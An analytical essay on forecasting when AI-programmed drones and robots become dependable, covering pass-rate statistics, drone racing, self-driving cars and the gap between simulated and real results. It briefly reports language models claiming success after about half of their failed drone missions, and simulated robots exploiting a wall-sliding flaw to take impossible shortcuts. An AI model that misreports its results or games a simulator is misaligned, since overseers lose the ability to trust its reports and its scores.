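A model that passes 74 percent of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten straight passes rule out only pass rates below 74 percent. It takes 29 runs without a failure to rule out pass rates below 90 percent, 59 to rule out rates below 95 percent, and 299 to rule out rates below 99 percent. With a single failure, ruling out rates below 99 percent takes 473 runs. As a rule of thumb, n successes in a row rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

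The average run also doesn't show how often a model passes. Suppose a model scores 105 percent of the baseline in nine runs and 40 percent in the tenth. Its average is 98.5 percent, which fails, although nine of its ten programs passed. Another model that scores 140 percent in five runs and 70 percent in the other five averages 105 percent, which passes, although half of its programs fail. Fable 5's three passes on average could hide either pattern, and reporting the number of passes next to each mean would show which.

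### Keeping the program that works

How much a one-in-ten pass rate matters depends on what the model produces. In direct control, every flight is a new attempt, and earlier successes don't help. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets lost or hits something on the other nine flights.

A coding agent can write several programs, test them in simulation and keep one that works. That program can then control later flights, including those of other drones of the same type, without the model having to solve the problem again. With a pass rate of 10 percent, thirty attempts give a 96 percent chance of at least one program that passes, and the failed attempts use little more than computing time. For software, the best run can therefore be a better guide than the average run to what a user would get.

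This works only if the test is good at catching faulty programs. Suppose 10 percent of the programs work, and the test accepts all of them but also accepts 5 percent of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it accepts 100 that work and 45 that don't, so nearly a third of the accepted programs are faulty. If the test accepted only 1 percent of the faulty programs, that share would fall to about 8 percent with the same model.

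The program with the best score out of ten probably had some luck, such as an easy starting position, and will tend to score lower when run again. Evaluators can correct for this by testing the chosen program on new simulated runs. They can also test it on a real drone, but a faulty program may fly it into a wall.

Agents can do some of the checking themselves, as Fable 5 did before some of its submissions. If later models check their work more thoroughly, they will submit fewer bad programs, and their average runs should move closer to their best runs.

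### Does the lag point to March 2027?

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. If average runs trail best runs by six months, a model whose average run passes all five sub-tasks should appear around March 2027.

That date rests on very little evidence. Anthropic measured a single six-month gap between two curves, both drawn from the same benchmark and the same fifteen models. New models came out about every two months, so either end of the gap could easily be off by a month or two. No second benchmark shows whether six months is typical.

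The lag also depends on how many times evaluators run the model. Suppose a model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of ten runs will then be about 31 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 50. If the average score of new models rises five points a month, it will take about six months to reach the earlier model's best of ten and about ten months to reach its best of a hundred.

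The speed of progress matters just as much. The record on Reconstruct rose by 19 points a month last summer, and at that pace a gap of 31 points would close in less than two months. Anthropic measured its lag before that rise, so a forecast of March could be too late. GPT-6 Astra's average may already be high enough to pass, since a report of at least one success per sub-task doesn't rule out ten successes. Andon Labs could check by averaging the results of the runs it already has.

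March could also be too early. The model has to pass all five sub-tasks on average, so the date depends on the slowest one, and mapping had been far behind the rest. A reasonable forecast might center on early 2027, with a wide range from autumn 2026 to the end of 2027. Even then, small failure rates on individual sub-tasks would add up over a whole flight.

### Drone racing: faster than people, but not yet dependable

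Drone racing has a longer record of physical performance, including timed races against people, and it shows how long a machine can be faster than people and still crash too often. The winning drones are purpose-built and fly with robot policies that learn to race. None of them uses a language model to write its software, so we can't use their history to predict how fast coding agents will improve.

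*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drones' top speed at one series of academic races rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. The winner of another 2019 competition, which offered a million-dollar prize, reached 9.2 metres per second, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. In 2022 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat champion-level pilots in several head-to-head races, and the results were published in 2023. Swift raced indoors, and its developers had trained part of its software with a motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the room to measure the drone's exact position.

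The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such outside aids. They supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and did not let the teams measure the track precisely. Bahnam and colleagues at Delft University of Technology won the knockout tournament against three human world champions. Their drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, and neither opponent recorded a time. In the final, neither the drone nor the human pilot recorded a time. Two other AI teams recorded no time in their quarter-finals and lost to pilots who took 23 or 24 seconds.

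The winner flew only three heats in the tournament, but the Delft team also counted its other flights. The team trained several controllers and named each after its best time in seconds. M17, which won a separate time trial, completed five of seven flights. It crashed twice, both times when the drone accelerated so hard that its motion sensor reached its limit and gave very wrong readings. After the team added a correction, M17 completed all three of its flights. By the arithmetic above, that result rules out only success rates below 37 percent. The evidence for the correction is stronger than those three flights alone, though, because the team had identified the cause of the crashes and the correction also gave the right answer when run on recordings of them.

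The most dependable controller, M23, completed 38 of 43 flights, or 88 percent, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 77 percent. M23 was also about seven seconds slower than M16, the fastest controller, and slower than at least three of the five times that human pilots recorded in the tournament. The Delft team's controller that could beat champions was a different one, so a forecaster who combined the best time with the best success rate would have overstated what any single controller could do.

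Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's failures to development work or hardware. Whether to count those failures depends on the forecast. Someone predicting how well AI can steer might leave out a flight that ended because of a loose cable, but someone predicting when a customer can rely on the drone has to include it.

The next season was a better test of dependability because the final had up to nine heats. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre, had the fastest autonomous drone, with a lap of 12.032 seconds according to Bernama. The drone faced the human champion Minchan Kim in the final. They had won four heats each when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Since it won only four of nine heats, the drone is unlikely to be able to beat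 Kim in more than about 75 percent of heats, despite its speed.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that Kim had an advantage because he could recover after a fall and the AI drone could not. Recovery can matter as much as avoiding mistakes. A drone that hits something on 10 percent of its flights but recovers four times out of five fails on 2 percent, the same rate as a drone that never recovers but hits things a fifth as often. None of the five Drone-Bench sub-tasks specifically scores what the drone does after a collision, although Follow includes finding a person again after losing sight of them.

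Readers could easily get the order of these races wrong. Science Robotics published the Delft team's work in October 2026, a year and a half after the race. DeGeurin (2026) reported on it the same day in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, and dated the win to November 2025. A human had won the following season by then.

### Self-driving cars: from test drives to a taxi service

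Driverless taxis appeared on the road long before they became a service, which took Waymo fifteen years from 2009, by Holson's dates. Company executives had expected a much shorter wait. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has collected twenty of their predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Progress was also uneven after the first services opened. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service later that year and closed it in December 2024. Waymo grew from three cities to five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But it stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, Brooks reported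 that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

A Waymo taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, but people still help it. Brooks describes customer agents passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. The companies don't publish how often a car needs remote help, and Brooks repeats a common belief that it is every few miles. A forecast that people could buy a ride in a car without a driver has come true in several cities, but a forecast that the cars would need no human help has not.

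A taxi company also has to worry about failures that are too rare to see in tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

If a self-driving car goes n miles without a fatal crash, the rule of 3/n gives 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its car is no worse. Showing that the car is slightly safer than people takes far more driving, because a small difference between two low rates is hard to tell from chance.

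Paddock said in a statement quoted by Automotive Fleet that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died during those miles, they would have shown only that the cars were no more than about 230 times as deadly as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock expected that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to collect enough miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

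Companies began carrying passengers without that proof, and the service now produces the evidence. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate that adds up to about 1,800 Waymo cars in five cities. If each drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about three years. But the company would change its software many times in that period, so no single version would have driven all those miles.

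By the same arithmetic, a benchmark can measure an indoor drone's common failures but not its very rare ones. Ten simulated runs are enough to show that a program often misses the doorway. But ruling out an injury rate above one in a million flights would take about three million flights without an injury. Simulated runs can replace those flights only if the simulation includes whatever causes the injuries.

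### One failure in 25

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, well above the 52 percent average of the household robot that completed most of Holson's challenges.

A 96 percent success rate still means one failure in 25 attempts. If the robot handles one part a minute and each part counts as one attempt, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift and have about a 9 percent chance of getting through an hour without a mistake. If it packed boxes of ten parts, about a third of the boxes would contain at least one error.

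Whether a factory could accept this failure rate depends on what happens after each failure. If the robot notices that it has dropped a part and calls someone who fixes the problem in two minutes, the 19 failures take up 38 minutes of a person's time per shift. One person could in principle look after a dozen such robots, as long as they didn't all need help at once. If each failure stops a line where fifty people work, the same 38 minutes waste more than thirty hours of labour. If the robot doesn't notice and packs the wrong part, someone has to inspect every box, and the factory loses much of the saving.

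The number of attempts also matters. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts and one that succeeds in 960 of 1,000 both score 96 percent, but the first robot's true success rate could be as low as 82 percent, while the second's could be as low as about 95 percent. Neither trial would show how the robot handles a new box design or a night shift unless the trial included them.

To go from 96 to 99 percent success, a robot has to eliminate three quarters of its failures. To reach 99.9 percent, it has to eliminate nine tenths of those that remain. Success rates near the top of the scale can make the remaining work look small, so forecasters should plot the failure rate instead, to see whether it is halving every few months or has stopped falling.

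### Brooks's case for a long wait

Since January 2018, Brooks has published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and graded them every year. He argues that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and wider economic change move at very different speeds, and that people make mistakes by expecting one to keep pace with another. On that view, a successful drone flight in September is some evidence about the state of research, but almost none about when drones will do the job routinely.

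He is especially doubtful about humanoids. In January 2026 he wrote that they had not demonstrated any practical work, that their grasping was painfully slow, and that companies' live demonstrations of handling objects relied on a person steering the robot. He expects deployable robot hands to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In the summer he added that nobody had a solid demonstration, which he defined as "one that works again and again", of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed or in the bathroom.

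SpaceX's total of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast adoption for a complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 household robots would become 50,000 in five years. One humanoid company's chief executive has predicted robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million.

Brooks's record is good, but the form of his predictions helps. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which can be wrong only if progress is faster than he expects. A cautious forecaster can score well for years by choosing late dates. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like this, but denies that it counts, because people help the cars remotely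 and the choice of stopping places is more limited than with a human driver. That reading of his 2018 prediction is defensible, but most passengers would probably say that the service had arrived. The production-line trial in November also counts against his January claim about practical work, though a proof of concept is far from a deployed workforce.

The main reply to Brooks comes from software. Anthropic points out that people came to trust coding agents with long tasks within a few months. Brooks himself wrote in January that coding assistants had made real progress over the previous year, though in what he called a narrow field. Because a coding agent writes the drone's software, the drone might improve as quickly. The robot-dog experiment fits this, since Claude went from failure to near-success in ten months.

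However, programmers quickly gave coding agents autonomy, partly because the agents' reliability improved fast and partly because mistakes in software are often easy to undo. A programmer can run the tests, reject a bad change and restore the old version in seconds. People will accept a fairly high failure rate under those conditions, but a drone that hits a person does harm that can't be undone.

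This suggests that the wait for a dependable drone depends on where it must fly. Making it work dependably in one known office could plausibly take months, because the problem is mostly software and the drones are already on sale, so Brooks's doubts about robot hands and walking machines hardly apply. A drone that flies among strangers in unfamiliar buildings faces rare but serious failures, as a self-driving taxi does, so the history of self-driving cars is a better guide to that wait. Fifteen years would be a poor central estimate, because today's models are far more capable than the software of 2009, but a forecast of a few months would need much stronger evidence than one successful flight.

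### When supervision starts to look like a cost

People may stop supervising a machine before it is dependable. Anthropic expects pressure to remove human supervision once models reliably pass the Drone-Bench baseline, but that baseline doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so a model could pass it and still fail too often for unsupervised use.

As failures become rarer, a supervisor costs more for each failure prevented. Suppose a supervisor costs 30 dollars an hour and watches six flights an hour. If one flight in ten would go wrong without help, each prevented failure costs 50 dollars. If one in a thousand would go wrong, each costs 5,000 dollars. An operator will pay that much to prevent a serious injury, but not to save a propeller. The supervisor may also become less useful as failures become rarer, since it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful flights.

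Waymo has already faced a version of this choice. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes they asked a person to confirm. So many asked at once that the answers came too slowly, and waiting cars blocked intersections. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when the service was new and was now adapting them to its larger scale. An update would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could drive on "more decisively".

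Brooks interprets this as Waymo removing a safety feature because it had too few people to operate it. Waymo could reply that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary. To judge between them, we would need to know how often the person overruled the car and what would have happened otherwise. If the person overruled the car once in 1,000 times and the result would otherwise have been a short delay, the confirmations did little good, but if it would have been a collision, they were worth keeping and Waymo needed more staff.

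The same count would help a drone operator decide when to reduce supervision. But when a drone follows the wrong person or flies through somebody's home, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in whether it is supervised. An operator who weighs only a supervisor's wages against repair bills will therefore stop supervising too early. Anthropic says that efficiency should not be the only consideration when physical security and privacy are at stake.

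## Do results on a computer carry over to the physical world?

Anyone deciding how closely to supervise a drone needs to know how often it fails in real buildings, but nearly all the Drone-Bench scores come from a simulated office. The *simulation gap* is the difference between performance in simulation and on the real machine. A forecaster who relies on simulated scores needs to know how large this gap is and whether it varies between models.

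### Where the gap comes from

A simulated robot moves exactly as far as its program tells it to unless the designers add errors, but real wheels slip and real motors overshoot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used measurements of a small wheeled robot's errors to show that the same series of commands can end in very different places. The simulator also supplied the robot's exact position, while estimates from the real robot's wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average. Because the robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of its goal, the researchers fitted a lidar, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres.

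Small differences in appearance can matter as much. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a robot policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its standard colours, but it succeeded 29 percent of the time with one version whose colours the researchers had matched to videos of the real arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base again coped worse with the change than another policy did.

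*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) varied the lighting and camera positions in two simple simulated tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in any light, but the older π0 ranged from 0 to 70 percent, even though the paper describes the policies as robust to lighting. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced π0.5's success rate to 60 percent. A simulator with that camera slightly out of place could therefore make a good policy look much worse than it is.

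Contact is hard to simulate because the result depends on friction and on how things bend. Yang and colleagues limited their test to rigid objects on a table, and they acknowledge that it does not fully cover cloth, cables, bags or jobs that need precise force. The airflow around drones is also hard to simulate. Near a wall or the floor, a drone flies through air that its own propellers have stirred up, and a simple simulator leaves this out.

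Some simulators also remove delay by pausing until the model responds, as Berman and colleagues' did. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) found that language models took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, to choose a drone's next command. A drone flying at two metres per second covers 1.2 to 6.2 metres in that time.

A simulation includes hardware faults only if somebody thinks to add them. For example, the limit on the Delft racing drone's motion sensor caused crashes that would not have happened in a simulation without that limit.

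A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator. In Kadian and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes steering smoother for people. Models trained by trial and error learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, and some of their recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. This failed on the real robot because it stopped whenever it touched something.

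If a program keeps checking a robot's position and correcting it, the robot may reach its goal even if the simulator gets each movement slightly wrong. That makes simulated navigation more trustworthy. But *RoboColiseum* (2026), which compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, warns that strong feedback of this kind can hide a mismatch between the simulated machine and the real one. A simulator whose scores match real ones on slow, constantly corrected movements might still be wrong about a fast turn or a hard push.

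### The right order and the right rate

A simulator can rank systems correctly without giving the right success rate for any of them. For example, if four drone programs each fly the same route many times in simulation and in a real office, their order from best to worst could be the same in both places even if every program's success rate is different.

| Program | Success in simulation | Success in the real office |
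|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 75% | 35% |
| C | 90% | 50% |
| D | 95% | 55% |

The programs rank in the same order in both columns, so someone choosing a program from the simulated results would correctly choose D. But every simulated success rate is 40 points too high. Program D fails on one flight in 20 in simulation and nine in 20 in reality.

Researchers usually report the agreement between simulated and real results as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, and here it is 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line. It is also 1 here, because the pairs stay on a straight line when every simulated score is 40 points too high. Neither correlation measures that error, so evaluators also have to subtract the real rate from the simulated one for each program and average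 the differences.

Spearman correlation also treats a harmless mix-up and a serious one alike. Swapping C and D in the simulator's ranking would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and so would swapping A and B. The second mistake is worse, because B's real success rate is 15 points higher than A's, while C and D differ by only 5. Li and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each program, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that program and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all the programs. A perfect ranking gives 0, swapping C and D gives (0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.025, and swapping A and B gives 0.075.

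Simulated scores that rank models correctly are enough for a forecaster who only wants to know whether new models are better than old ones. But predicting when a drone will succeed on 90 percent of flights requires simulated success rates that match the real ones. In this example, a forecaster relying on the simulated scores would predict that drones reach 90 percent when program C is released, although C succeeds on only half of its real flights.

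### What earlier comparisons found

Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room, copied it into a simulator, and tested nine navigation models in both. Each model drove five routes in three layouts of cardboard obstacles, three times per route, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. With settings much like those of a public competition in 2019, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. When the measure also included route efficiency, the correlation was 0.60, but nine of the 36 pairs of models still ranked in a different order in the simulator than in the real room.

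They then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random movement error. The best combination, no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation for success to 0.84 and reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from nine to five. The real runs had taken 40.5 hours, and the simulator could repeat them in under a minute.

The 0.84 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted these nine models in this one room. New models would be a fairer test. The adjusted simulator also still overestimated some models and underestimated others. The three models that estimated distances from ordinary camera pictures all did better in the real room than in the adjusted simulator.

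The best setting had no movement error, which is surprising because real robots do make such errors. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the errors they added did not resemble those the robot made in their room. A simulator that is more realistic in one respect can therefore predict worse. Li and colleagues found the same with appearance. Matching the colours of the drawers and the robot, but not the background, increased the difference between simulated and real success from 27 to 33 points. Matching all three reduced it to 14. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a simulator by paired runs, in simulation and on hardware, rather than by how real it looks.

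Simulated results predict real ones much better when the simulation closely copies the actual set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real results on four tasks with a general-purpose simulated benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, meaning that systems that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. With simulations built to resemble the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

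Li and colleagues' SIMPLER extended such comparisons to robot arms that handle objects. They put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated motors until the arm followed recorded movements. Across about 1,500 real and simulated attempts, the policies ranked in much the same order in simulation as on real robots. For six policies on one robot, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the average rank violation was 0.056. However, three of the six were the same policy at the beginning of its training, 15 percent of the way through, and at the end, and it is much easier to tell a trained policy from a barely trained one than to rank two good ones.

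SIMPLER was less accurate about success rates, which Li and colleagues had not tried to reproduce. The difference of 14 points was the best they achieved on the drawer tasks. Changing the weight of a can, or the friction of the gripper or the drawers, moved success rates by up to 15 percent, but the ranking remained useful. A forecaster could therefore have used SIMPLER to tell that one policy was clearly better than another, but not whether a policy succeeded 70 or 85 percent of the time.

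### Can simulators rank today's robots?

Ranking robots by simulated scores is only worthwhile if researchers know the real ranking. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) produced one with evaluators at seven universities. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The researchers ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts in all. A conventional real-world test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, agreed less well with the full results than the ranking from paired comparisons did. Tests on hardware can also misrank policies if they cover too few situations.

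Yang and colleagues compared RoboArena's ranking with their own simulated test, in which every policy attempted each of 120 tasks ten times. Four policies had scores on both. They succeeded in 28.0, 15.5, 5.0 and 3.4 percent of simulated attempts and ranked in the same order on RoboArena.

That is encouraging, but four policies can come in only 24 orders, so a random ranking would be right about 4 percent of the time. The bottom two differed by 19 successes in 1,200 attempts each, so chance could have reversed their order. The comparison also can't show whether the simulated success rates are right, because RoboArena reports Elo ratings, which are based on which policies beat which others. If every policy failed twice as often, the ratings might hardly change.

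Agreement was similarly close in other comparisons with RoboArena. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, though the results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real attempts. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the usual physics software with a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would show. Its correlation with RoboArena across eight policies was 0.989, and the agreement was closer when the test included more varied rooms and tasks.

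However, *AnyRank* (2026) concludes that existing simulators and video-generating networks predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are many and varied. For RoboArena policies, the overall correlation between simulated and real results was high, but only because one policy was much worse than the rest. The simulated results predicted the order of the other policies poorly.

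For example, suppose five policies succeed 5, 50, 52, 54 and 56 percent of the time in the physical world, and the same policies succeed 5, 56, 54, 52 and 50 percent of the time in a simulator. The simulator ranks the four good policies in reverse order, yet the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates is 0.98.

A simulator that can distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-6 Astra may be useless for deciding which of two models released in the same month is better. This limitation matters more for forecasting than for most uses of a simulator, because frontier scores depend on comparisons between the best models. A forecaster should therefore ask for the correlation among the leading systems alone, or for the real-world difference in performance between each pair of models that the simulator ranked in the wrong order.

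A simulator's tasks can also be too hard to show which policies are better. *MESA* (2026) trained policies on data from its own simulator and found that their ranking broadly agreed with RoboArena's, with one pair swapped. Versions trained only on real-robot data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked reliably.

### Drones in simulation and in the air

Ramos Silva and Burke had language models control drones through commands such as taking off or flying to a point, while an ordinary autopilot kept the drone stable. Eleven models each flew eight simulated missions, five times with each of two autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4. Smaller sets of flights brought the simulated total to 1,010. The researchers used recorded flight data to judge whether a mission had succeeded. This mattered because the models reported success after 62 of the 124 failures in the whole study.

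In simulation, changing the autopilot changed the models' success rates. On six routine missions, the lowest pass rate for any model was 76 percent with ArduPilot and 60 percent with PX4. On a mission that required uploading a flight plan, five models passed every time with ArduPilot. With PX4, only three did, and another three never passed. A fault in the researchers' own software caused many of the PX4 failures. The models still ranked in nearly the same order with both autopilots (Spearman correlation 0.93). Since success rates varied this much between two simulations, a forecaster can hardly expect them to stay the same outdoors.

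The scoring rule made an even bigger difference. The simplest mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds before landing. Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 percent of their routine flights with ArduPilot when the score left out the length of the hover, but only one did when the score included it.

The researchers also scored 27 real flights by small drones in netted cages, and 25 (93 percent) succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke rightly call these flights demonstrations and keep them out of each model's pass rate. The 93 percent isn't directly comparable with the simulated rates, because the real drones flew below three metres and no faster than two metres per second, while the simulated missions included climbs to 20 metres and legs of 60 metres.

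The 27 flights also left out some unsuccessful attempts. In one demonstration, models from five providers each had to fly two drones, one at a time. The task was to take off, choose a random direction, move one metre and land. All ten pairs of model and drone eventually succeeded, but they needed twenty attempts in total. If each pair stopped after its first success, half of the attempts failed. Even the successes were hard to measure, because the error in the drone's estimated position was about as large as the one-metre move. An observer could confirm the direction but not the exact distance, which a simulator would have recorded perfectly.

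Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) came closer to a paired test in *Fly-by-Code*, which used coding agents to program a drone with a robot arm. An agent wrote a program, ran it in simulation, investigated what had gone wrong, and could revise the program up to ten times. It ended with a successful program in 9 of 10 simulated trials on a task that involved putting two tools away, and in 4 of 10 on a harder task, opening a cabinet and moving a bottle from it to a basket. The researchers then ran finished programs on a real drone without changing the code. These programs completed the tool task in 4 of 5 attempts and the cabinet task in 3 of 5.

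The two cabinet success rates measure different things, so they don't show that the task was easier in reality. The 40 percent in simulation is how often an agent developed a working program, while the 60 percent in reality is how often a program already refined in simulation worked on the drone. Measuring the simulation gap would require running the same finished programs many times in both settings. The real figure also comes from only five attempts, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

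Still, the real attempts are good evidence that code written in simulation can work on hardware. Each attempt lasted eight or nine minutes, the real scenes differed from the simulated ones, and the drone's starting position varied. In the cabinet task, the drone opened the left door in all five attempts and the right door in four, picked up the bottle in four, and put it in the basket in three. No single step was an obvious bottleneck, but two isolated failures reduced the success rate for the whole task to 60 percent.

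These programs relied on existing software for motion planning and flight control, which handled much of the difference between the simulated drone and the real one. Drone-Bench programs have to do more of this work themselves. That may be one reason Fable 5 passed the navigation test in simulation but flew a real drone into a wall, although Anthropic blamed the map.

### When people have to carry out the work

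Language models can also help people by different amounts on written tests and in physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions answered on a computer from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. If the models helped as much in a laboratory, novices who used them should have completed far more work than those who did not.

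The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

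If the completion rate had risen in the same proportion as accuracy on the written questions, about 17 people with language models would have finished instead of four. So few people finished in either group that the ratio between the two completion rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. That range allows for a smaller benefit but excludes the more than threefold improvement on the written questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and tasks. Newer models may also help more. Still, a forecaster using only the written results would have greatly overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory.

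### Which forecasts need real runs?

Robots' scores in simulation are rising quickly. The best policy in Yang and colleagues' study succeeded in 28 percent of attempts in April 2026. By December, a system called AMP1 led NVIDIA's leaderboard for the same test with 86 percent. Such a large increase across 120 tasks is strong evidence that robot control is improving, and the agreement with RoboArena makes it likely that real performance is improving too.

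It is much weaker evidence that AMP1 would succeed in 86 percent of attempts on a real robot. The comparison with RoboArena covered only policies that scored between 3 and 28 percent, so it didn't test the ranking near the top. The leaderboard also lists AMP1 as an agent based on a language model, while the four compared systems were robot policies, so AMP1's simulation gap may be different. The gap could be smaller if AMP1 checks its work more carefully, or larger if it found a flaw like the sliding walls.

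Evaluators can estimate the gap by testing a few systems both in simulation and in the real world. In the example with four drone programs, A, B and C each did 40 points worse in the real office than in simulation. An evaluator who had measured this could have predicted that D, which scored 95 percent in simulation, would succeed on about 55 percent of real flights. Thirty real flights would be enough to check the prediction, because the measured success rate would probably fall within 18 points of the true rate, and 55 and 95 percent are 40 points apart. Evaluators should repeat the check whenever a new model sets a record, because the gap is most likely to change then.

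Finding rare failures takes many more real flights, just as it takes more real driving for self-driving cars. Suppose window reflections make a drone lose its position once in 200 flights, and the simulator has no reflections. About 600 real flights would probably reveal the problem, but even a million simulated ones would not. Once engineers know the cause, they can add reflections to the simulator and test a fix thousands of times.

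The forecast that average runs will pass every Drone-Bench sub-task around early 2027 is about simulated runs. To see what this means for real drones, Andon Labs could fly GPT-6 Astra's programs thirty times in the office and run the same programs in a simulated copy of the office. If the drone crashed much more often in the office than in the simulation, dependable real flights would probably come later than the simulated trend suggests.

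## How much do a few tasks say about other tasks, places and machines?

Thirty more flights in the Andon Labs office would show how dependable GPT-6 Astra's programs are there, but much less about how dependable they would be in a hospital, in a warehouse or on a different drone. Anthropic acknowledges that the drone flew slowly, in one office, with few people around, but most of the forecasts people want from Drone-Bench are about other settings.

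Running a program more times in one office tells us little about whether it would work in others. Ten passes in a row rule out pass rates below 74 percent, but only for that office. Ten runs there still count as a sample of one office, so even if the program always works there, we can rule out only that it works in fewer than 5 percent of offices. If it worked in ten offices picked at random, we could rule out that it works in fewer than 74 percent of all offices.

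Anyone who extends the forecast to drone work in general, or to robots in general, also makes several assumptions:

- The hardest part of the new job will improve about as fast as mapping did.
- The new building is no harder to map and fly through.
- Models can program the new machine as easily as they program the drone.
- The evaluators didn't happen to choose tasks on which models were about to improve.

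### Other drone tests

Holder's DroneBench divides drone control into four engineering tasks. The model must work out how an unfamiliar system responds to commands, estimate a drone's position from patchy sensor readings, write a controller that flies a simulated drone from one place to another, and train a network to follow arrows in pictures. Claude's score rose from about 20 percent to 60 percent in the three months ending with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Holder ran the expensive arrow task only once for each model, so the sample was small, but the scores rose as they did in Drone-Bench.

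A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 percent in May 2026. As a forecast of the whole office flight, that would have been about four months early, closer than any of the curves fitted to Reconstruct. But the closeness would have been luck, because DroneBench has no mapping task, and mapping was the part delaying the flight.

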